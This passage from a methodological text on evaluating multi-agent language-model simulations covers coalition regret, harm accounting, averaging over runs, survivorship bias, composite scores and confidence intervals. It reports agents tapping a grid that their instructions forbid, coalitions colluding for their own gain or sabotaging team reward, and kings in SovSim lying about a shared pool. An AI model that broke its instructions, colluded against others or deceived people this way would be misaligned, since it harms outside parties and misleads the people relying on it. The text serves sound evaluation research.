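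Claude's low survival rate had a different cause. Judging from the published averages, its groups seem to have used the whole battery but divided it unequally. If two agents each take the maximum of 5 units, they survive and the other two run out of power. The survival rate is then 50%, close to the 45% that Mohammadi and Yavari report. Unlike the harm to people, this unequal division can be seen in the agents' payoffs.

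The grid is unlimited, and the simulation doesn't track which homes or hospitals lose power, so the thirty-sixth tap counts as much as the first. In reality, the first might go unnoticed and a later one might shut down an intensive care unit. The number of taps is therefore better evidence of how readily a model will do something its instructions describe as harmful than of how much damage it would cause.

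### A coalition inside a cooperative team

When agents work as a team, some may gain at the others' expense without making the team less successful. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for detecting this. Its tasks include allocating software jobs and scheduling hospital patients, and the joint reward in each task is the sum of the rewards credited to each agent.

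If *a* is the list of all the agents' actions, *F*(*a*) is the joint reward and *a*\* is the best possible list of actions, then

Overall regret = *F*(*a*\*) − *F*(*a*)

This is the reward that the team missed. In their results, Nakamura and colleagues rescale it so that 0 means the team did as well as possible. They also calculate a regret for each agent, holding everyone else's actions fixed:

*δ*ᵢ = the most that agent *i* could have earned by changing only its own action − what it earned

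A coalition is a subset of agents that coordinate for their own purposes. Its advantage is the difference between two averages:

Coalition advantage = mean *δ*ᵢ outside the coalition − mean *δ*ᵢ inside the coalition

A positive value means that the coalition's members came closer to their individual best than the others did.

Suppose a team of four needs two agents to do support work. Those two earn 4 each, and the other two earn 10 each. A support agent that abandoned this work would earn 7, so its regret is 3, but the others would lose more than it gained. The best possible joint reward is therefore 28, whoever does the support work. Now suppose two of the four agents form a coalition. If one coalition member and one outsider do the support work, mean regret is 1.5 in both groups and the coalition advantage is 0. If both outsiders do it, mean regret is 3 for the outsiders and 0 for the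 coalition, so the coalition advantage is 3. Overall regret is 0 in both cases because the joint reward is still 28.

The joint reward stays high in this example because the team needs somebody to do the work but doesn't depend on who does it. Something similar happened in the hospital simulation when the coalition included the agent that allocates shared supplies. When these coalitions pursued their own reward, overall regret was 0.04 to 0.09, about the same as for teams without a coalition. The coalitions' own regret was only 0.02 to 0.08, and their advantage was usually positive. When they aimed to damage the joint reward even at their own expense, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. The joint reward was therefore a much better indicator of sabotage than of self-enrichment.

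Coalition advantage can also miss harm because it compares agents' regrets rather than their payoffs. Suppose two colluding agents claim the only two jobs worth 10, leaving two outsiders with jobs worth 4, and a second claim on the same job pays nothing. No agent could earn more by changing only its own choice, so every agent's regret is 0. The coalition's advantage is therefore 0, even though its members earned more than twice as much as the outsiders. To detect this harm, a researcher has to compare each agent's reward with what it earned in a run without the coalition.

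A positive advantage doesn't prove collusion. Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models, giving two randomly chosen agents a private channel but no instruction to favour each other. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19, but roughly half would show a rise if the channel had no effect. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the results don't show that agents generally used the channel to gain an advantage.

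### Who counts as affected

In the auctions and the hospital team, the affected agents are easy to identify because they take part in the simulation. Outside the simulation, there is no natural point at which to stop adding affected people. The polluted river could harm the town, people who fish further downstream and farmers who irrigate their fields. Widget production could also benefit customers, who presumably want the widgets. A researcher who adds an account for the town but not for the customers counts an outside loss and ignores an outside gain, which biases the result against production.

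A workable rule is to list the affected parties before the first run, including likely winners as well as losers, and to explain why others were left out. The easiest parties to include are those whose situation follows from something the software already tracks, such as the share of clean water. If working out a party's situation requires many further assumptions, an event count may be less misleading than a payoff that looks precise.

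The results also depend on how many parties the town is counted as. In the first river run, the town loses 300. The minimum welfare in the enlarged group is −300 if the town is a single party, but −0.3 if it is 1,000 residents who share the loss equally. Total welfare is 300 in both cases, but the mean falls from 50 to about 0.3 because the group has 1,005 members instead of six. Separate figures for owners and residents avoid this problem, since adding residents does not change the owners' mean.

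### Pricing a harm without a market

A researcher who wants to include harm in the agents' payoffs has to give it a numerical value. In the hospital simulation, for example, patients are not agents and have no payoffs of their own, but their treatment is part of the agents' joint reward. A patient who completes every step of treatment adds 1,000 points, minus one for each hour from arrival to completion. For other patients, the agents lose 500 points for each step they fail to schedule. They lose 300 for each step that takes place without the necessary supplies, such as anaesthetics. The agents also gain 15 points for each unit of supplies one hospital sends to another and lose 10 for each unit a hospital has left at the end.

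With these numbers, the joint reward reflects what happens to patients, but it also lets gains offset harms at fixed rates. Sending 20 units of supplies between hospitals cancels the penalty for one treatment given without the necessary supplies, whether or not any patient needed the units. Each extra hour a patient waits subtracts one point, however ill the patient is. Nakamura and colleagues needed some weights to define a common goal for the team, and these may serve that purpose well enough. But they are not estimates of how much the harm matters, and the joint reward shouldn't be read as if they were.

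A researcher can calculate the weight on outside harm at which a conclusion would change, instead of choosing a single weight. In the river example, producing 10 pallets per owner gives a higher combined total than producing 5 only if the town loses less than 1 per percentage point of pollution. In the power-grid game under scarcity, an average of 2.2 more agents survived with Gemini 2.0 Flash than with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but there were also 35.9 more taps. Gemini comes out ahead only if one agent's survival is worth more than about 16 taps. Most readers can reject that trade without knowing exactly how much weight to give a tap.

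Another option is to set a limit on the harm instead of subtracting it from the payoff, and to compare payoffs only among runs that stay within the limit. This fits the power-grid game better than subtraction does, because the instructions forbid the agents to use the grid. But a limit of zero treats a run with one tap the same as a run with 36. Claude's average of 0.1 corresponds to a single tap in ten runs, and a limit of zero would exclude that run. Reporting both the share of runs that break the limit and the average number of taps would show the difference between occasional and heavy use.

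### Adding the losses or reporting them apart

Even if a researcher subtracts harm to people from the total, the agents' gains can cancel it, just as one agent's gain can cancel another's loss. Suppose the researcher values each unit of power in the survival game at 1 and the harm from each tap at 8. Gemini's 36 taps then add 360 for the agents' gains and subtract 288 for the harm to people, so the total rises by 72. Each further tap raises it by another 2.

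Giving the harm more weight would solve the problem in this game, but it wouldn't make totals safe in general, because a large enough gain to the agents offsets the harm at any finite weight. Sometimes the gain should offset the harm. If a factory can make medicine for thousands of people but will turn a river slightly cloudy, a researcher who refuses to weigh the two will give poor advice. The combined total is useful for that decision if the researcher can defend the weight and somebody could compensate those harmed or justify their loss to them.

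Separate reporting is better for detecting harm. If a table gives the agents' payoffs, each outside party's account and the event counts in separate columns, with the events in their own units, a gain in one column can't hide a loss in another. But separate columns often produce no overall ranking, so a benchmark that needs a single winner will have to combine them. Publishing the columns along with the weights used to combine them lets readers repeat the calculation with their own weights.

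## Averaging over runs, lost agents and combined scores

A researcher who has recorded every payoff and harmful event still has to reduce many runs to a few published numbers, which can hide harm even if the measure is good. Averaging over runs can cancel out the losses of different agents, and leaving out the agents that failed can omit their losses. A combined score can give a serious loss so little weight that nobody notices it.

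### Equal prospects and equal outcomes

Suppose four agents play a game four times, and in each run a different agent gets nothing:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Run 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Run 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Run 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Agent's average | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

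The Gini coefficient is 0 if the researcher averages each agent's payoffs across runs and then measures inequality, but 0.25 if the researcher measures inequality within each run and then averages the results. If agent 1 got nothing in every run, both methods would give 0.25.

The Gini coefficient of the agents' averages across runs shows how equal their prospects were before a run began, and the average of the within-run coefficients shows how equal the outcomes were. Researchers who study fair division call equal prospects ex-ante fairness and equal outcomes ex-post fairness. According to *On picking sequences for chores* (2022), ex-post fairness concerns only the final allocation, while ex-ante fairness concerns the range of allocations that the procedure might have produced.

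The order of averaging matters for the minimum too. In the example, the lowest average is 7.5, but the average of the lowest payoffs is 0. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study the same difference for costs when choosing where to place a shared facility. Suppose two people live 2 km apart, and a coin toss decides which of them gets the facility at home. Each travels 1 km on average, the same as if the facility were halfway between them. But after the toss, one of them always has to travel 2 km. The coin toss therefore has the same highest expected cost as the midpoint, but twice the expected highest cost.

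Barak and Talgam-Cohen note that the expected highest cost is never below the highest expected cost. For payoffs, the lowest payoff in each run, averaged over runs, is never above the lowest of the agents' average payoffs. The Gini coefficient follows no such rule when totals differ between runs. If two agents get 100 and 0 in one run and 1 each in a second run that collapses, the coefficients for the two runs are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. The agents' average payoffs are 50.5 and 0.5, which have a coefficient of 0.49. The collapsed run has half the weight in the average of the coefficients but almost no effect on the coefficient of the average payoffs.

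Equal prospects have some value even when outcomes are unequal. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, points out that society accepts randomised experiments, which treat people equally beforehand and unequally afterwards. He adds that modern medical ethics permits this only when nobody can tell in advance which treatment is better. A game that always leaves one agent with nothing doesn't meet that condition, because everyone knows that the losing position is worse. If each run represents a different group of people, a good result in the second run also doesn't help the person who lost in the first.

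A report needs both figures because they point to different problems. High inequality within runs but equal averages across them suggests that every run produces a loser and chance decides who it is. If the averages are also unequal, one agent or role may be at a lasting disadvantage, though luck can produce the same result when there are few runs. If the software in the example picked the loser at random each time, four runs would produce four different losers only 9% of the time.

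To average an agent's payoffs over runs, a researcher must also decide what counts as the same agent from one run to the next. In SovSim the boss has the same role in every run, so the role is the obvious choice. Names would be a poor choice in a market that reassigns them at random, because the averages would even out over many runs however badly the sellers did.

An average of within-run coefficients can still hide a rare, very unequal run. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) contrasts rules that require every possible outcome to be fair with rules about the expected fairness of the outcome, which allow some outcomes to be worse. With four agents, three runs that each have a coefficient of 0.25 have the same average as two perfectly equal runs and one in which a single agent takes everything. Reporting the worst run next to the average reveals the difference.

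The order of averaging also matters within a run. When agents take turns cleaning a river, their payoffs are unequal at any moment but can be equal over the whole episode. The episode total is usually the better figure, because agents keep what they earned earlier. But a bad month that forces an agent out of the game can matter more than its effect on the total.

### Agents that drop out

Suppose eight agents end a run with 10 each, and two others starve after collecting 2 each. A researcher who computes the results only for agents still active at the end gets a much better picture:

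| | All ten agents | The eight survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 84 | 80 |
| Mean | 8.4 | 10 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.15 | 0 |
| Minimum | 2 | 10 |

The mean, the Gini coefficient and the minimum all improve because the agents that did worst are missing, which is survivorship bias. Only the total gets worse, falling by less than 5%.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents harvest a shared resource without knowing the payoff formula. Each agent must consume a fixed amount every round, and the software removes any agent whose savings fall below zero. The group's survival time ends when the resource runs out or the first agent starves, whichever happens first, so a group cannot improve its score by losing its weakest members.

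The rule also detects a failure that GovSim's survival measures would miss. When the resource grew quickly, groups of smaller models sometimes harvested too little and starved if they began with altruistic norms, such as preserving the lake for future generations. A researcher who looked only at the lake would have counted those groups as successful.

However, the rule gives a group that loses one agent in round 20 the same survival time as a group that loses everyone in that round. The survival time also doesn't show whether the lake's stock collapsed or an agent starved. Publishing the number of starved agents and the remaining stock separately would solve both problems.

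In other studies, researchers can keep lost agents in the payoff vector and record zeros for the rounds they missed. They should then divide each agent's total by the planned number of rounds. In a twelve-round run, an agent that earns 6 in three rounds and then starves averages 2 per round survived, the same as an agent that earns 24 over all twelve. Its average per planned round is only 0.5.

Early collapse can distort results even if the software never removes an agent. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, the over-usage rate for GPT-4o-mini peasants facing a king is 0%, but those peasants made only one decision per run before the king emptied the pool. Another table lists the round in which subordinates first took too much. The entry for these peasants is "None", which, according to the caption, can mean either sustained cooperation or early collapse.

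Pooling rounds also gives more weight to groups that last longer. Of the 115 rounds in which kings could lie about the pool, 83 came from GPT-4o and o3. The o4-mini kings had only six such rounds and announced the true size in three of them. The pooled rate of lying is 94%, compared with 90% if each of the six models counts equally. The difference is small here because most models lied nearly all the time.

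### How a combined score can mislead

Some studies merge several measures into one composite score. Kulshreshtha and colleagues, who put an uncooperative agent into GovSim groups, call theirs "system health":

*H* = 100 × [*m̂* + *q̂* + *ĝ* + (1 − *ê*) + (1 − *ô*)] / 5

Here *m* is survival time, *q* the survival rate, *g* the mean gain, *e* the Gini coefficient and *o* over-usage. The hat means that they divide each measure by its maximum, but they don't specify what that maximum is. The natural reading is 12 months, a survival rate of 1 and a gain of 120, with the last two measures already on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5-mini groups with an uncooperative agent, this gives

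100 × (0.500 + 0.200 + 0.459 + 0.800 + 0.826) / 5 = 55.7

The published score is 23.2. Of the twelve scores in the main results, only the two perfect scores of 100 match this reading.

All twelve match if the maximum is instead the higher of the same model's two results, one from the cooperative groups and one from the groups with an uncooperative agent. (The survival rate for Mistral-7B was zero in both, and it adds nothing to either score.) The choice of maximum changes the results considerably:

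| Groups | Months survived | Mean gain | Published score | Score with fixed maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, cooperative | 12.0 | 120.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, one uncooperative agent | 6.0 | 55.1 | 23.2 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, cooperative | 8.0 | 51.4 | 79.7 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, one uncooperative agent | 2.0 | 22.7 | 13.8 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-7B, cooperative | 1.0 | 20.0 | 64.0 | 35.4 |
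| Mistral-7B, one uncooperative agent | 1.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

Readers can't use the published scores to compare models. With an uncooperative agent, Mistral-7B scores 40.0 and GPT-5-mini 23.2, although the GPT-5-mini groups lasted six times as long, collected nearly three times as much and had far less over-usage (17% against 80%). The two models' Gini coefficients were almost the same. Mistral-7B gets the maximum score for survival time and gain because its cooperative groups did just as badly on both.

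This scaling also removes most of the information about inequality. For every model, the groups with an uncooperative agent had the higher Gini coefficient of the pair, so their equality term is always zero, whether the coefficient is 0.07, as for Mistral-Large, or 0.33, as for Llama-3.1-405B.

Even with fixed maxima, the weights can make inequality almost invisible. Shen and colleagues, who tested how stated relationships between agents affect cooperation in GovSim, combine the same five measures as

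*S* = (2/8) × survival time + (2/8) × survival rate + (2/8) × (1 − over-usage) + (1/8) × gain + (1/8) × equality

They rescale each measure so that its theoretical maximum is 1, and report *S* in points out of 100. If the equality score falls from 1 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, *S* falls by only 6.25 points.

GovSim's rules allow an extreme case in which three agents share a full lake, one takes 50 tons every month, and the other two take nothing. The lake recovers each time, the group's gain is the highest possible, and no harvest exceeds the limit for the whole group. The equality score is 1/3, the lowest possible for three agents, but this lowers *S* by only 8.3 points, to 91.7. A lake that lasted four months fewer would lower *S* by the same amount through the survival-time term alone.

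Shen and colleagues describe *S* as a sustainability-oriented score and chose the weights for that purpose. It measures whether the group preserved the resource, with three quarters of the weight on survival and over-usage. A reader who treats *S* as a measure of how well the agents fared will miss nearly all the inequality. Anyone who publishes a composite score should report the maxima, the weights and each component, and check whether the ranking changes under other reasonable weights.

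### Uncertainty with five runs

Many of these experiments have only five runs per condition because language-model calls cost money. The mean can then describe an outcome that no run produced. In SovSim's boss game, the total payoff for o3 groups was 704 ± 360. Two of the five runs lasted all twelve rounds and three collapsed early, so readers would learn more from the five separate totals.

SovSim's 95% confidence intervals are probably also too narrow. For o4-mini kings who could lie, the over-usage rate is 80.0% ± 39.2. Four runs at 100% and one at 0% give exactly this result with 1.96, the multiplier for large samples. The standard multiplier for five observations is 2.78, which makes an interval about 42% wider. The o3 interval would grow from ±360 to about ±510. The intervals for the GPT-5 groups' totals still wouldn't overlap, at roughly 942 ± 7 with a boss and 925 ± 4 without one.

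The o4-mini interval extends to 119%, which is impossible for a rate. This is another reason to publish the individual values when there are only five.

Each role needs its own interval because the total can be precise even when the split between roles is uncertain. SovSim reports these intervals for over-usage. In the boss game with o3, the workers took more than their share in 37.6% of decisions (± 25.9) and the boss in 25.2% of rounds (± 13.9). The averages suggest that the workers over-used more often, but the intervals overlap so much that five runs are too few to tell.

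To calculate a role's interval, a researcher should first average the role's members within each run. Three workers in five runs provide five independent results, not fifteen, because workers in the same run share a pool and react to the same boss. Shen and colleagues therefore bootstrap by run to estimate uncertainty. They draw five runs with replacement from each condition, keeping each run's agents and months together, and recompute the difference in *S*. Five runs allow 3,125 ordered draws per condition, few enough to try every combination.

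They compared groups whose agents had entirely positive relationships with groups whose agents had entirely negative ones. In ten of twelve comparisons, the whole interval for the difference was above zero. The other two used the model Qwen-3-32B. In one of those, the difference was 24.7 points, with an interval from −13.7 to 63.4. Complete monopoly by one agent changes *S* by much less than the width of that interval.

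Resampling cannot reveal an outcome that occurred in none of the five runs. If an agent starves in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that none will starve in five runs, and a researcher needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Five runs without a starved agent are compatible with a true rate as high as 45%.

Researchers can get more from the same number of runs by pairing seeds, which means using the same set of random seeds in both conditions and comparing the results seed by seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the estimated difference with *n* seeds per condition:

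Variance with paired seeds = variance with independent seeds − (2/*n*) × covariance of the two outcomes

If a seed that produces high inequality in one condition tends to do so in the other, the covariance is positive and pairing removes the shared variation. Pairing makes no difference if the covariance is zero, and makes the estimate less precise if it is negative.

Sharma tested this in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a government learned a tax policy that balanced output against inequality, with or without a universal basic income. Over 22 seeds (44 runs), basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when Sharma paired the runs by seed, but −0.097 to 0.018 when Sharma treated them as independent. Judging by these widths, it would take about twenty times as many independent runs to match the paired precision.

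Pairing runs may help less with language-model agents. In Sharma's simulation the seed fixes all the randomness, but researchers who use a commercial model often cannot control how it samples its replies. They can still pair everything their own software decides, such as starting positions and random events. In Erlei and Meub's credence-goods markets, for instance, consumers may have had more small problems in one condition than in the other. Giving both conditions the same set of problem sequences, with a different sequence for each market, would have prevented that.

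### From the log to the table

A researcher can avoid most of these errors by processing the results in a fixed order:

1. Before the first run, fix the group labels (such as role, model, and focal or background population), the baseline for shortfalls, the affected third parties and the events that count as harm. Anyone who chooses groups after seeing the results can pick a grouping that hides a gap or exaggerates one.
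2. Log every agent's payoff in every round, with zeros after an agent drops out. Log each harmful event and the reason the run ended.
3. Add up each agent's payoffs to get one payoff vector per run, including every agent that started.
4. From each vector, compute the total, the Gini coefficient, the minimum, and the focal and background returns. Compute each agent's shortfall and add the shortfalls up by group. Put the count of harm events in its own column.
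5. Only then average over runs. Calculate intervals with the run as the unit, show the worst run, and add the Gini coefficient of the agents' or roles' averages.
6. Publish the payoff vectors and event logs so that readers can apply other measures.

Suppose two focal agents and two background agents play three runs. The payoff vectors, with the focal agents first, are (12, 8, 6, 6), (10, 14, 6, 2) and (14, 14, 0, 4). One background agent starves in the third run and stays in the vector with a payoff of 0. Every agent's outside option is worth 5. In reference runs with the same seeds but other agents in the focal places, every agent got 8.

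| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Reference runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Minimum welfare | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2.7 | 8 |
| Focal return | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Background return | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Focal agents' shortfall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background agents' shortfall | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
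| Harm events | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The total is the same in every run, but the background return is half its reference value. Over the three runs, the focal agents average 12 each and the background agents 4 each. The Gini coefficient of these per-agent averages is 0.25, compared with an average of 0.29 within runs, so most of the inequality comes from a gap between the two populations that persists across runs.

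Three runs are still too few to be sure of that gap. The background return fell by 2, 4 and 6 compared with the reference runs. The mean loss is 4, with a 95% interval from a loss of 9 to a gain of 1. The researcher should run more seeds before concluding that the new agents usually hurt the others, but should report the starved agent and the six harmful events whatever those runs show.
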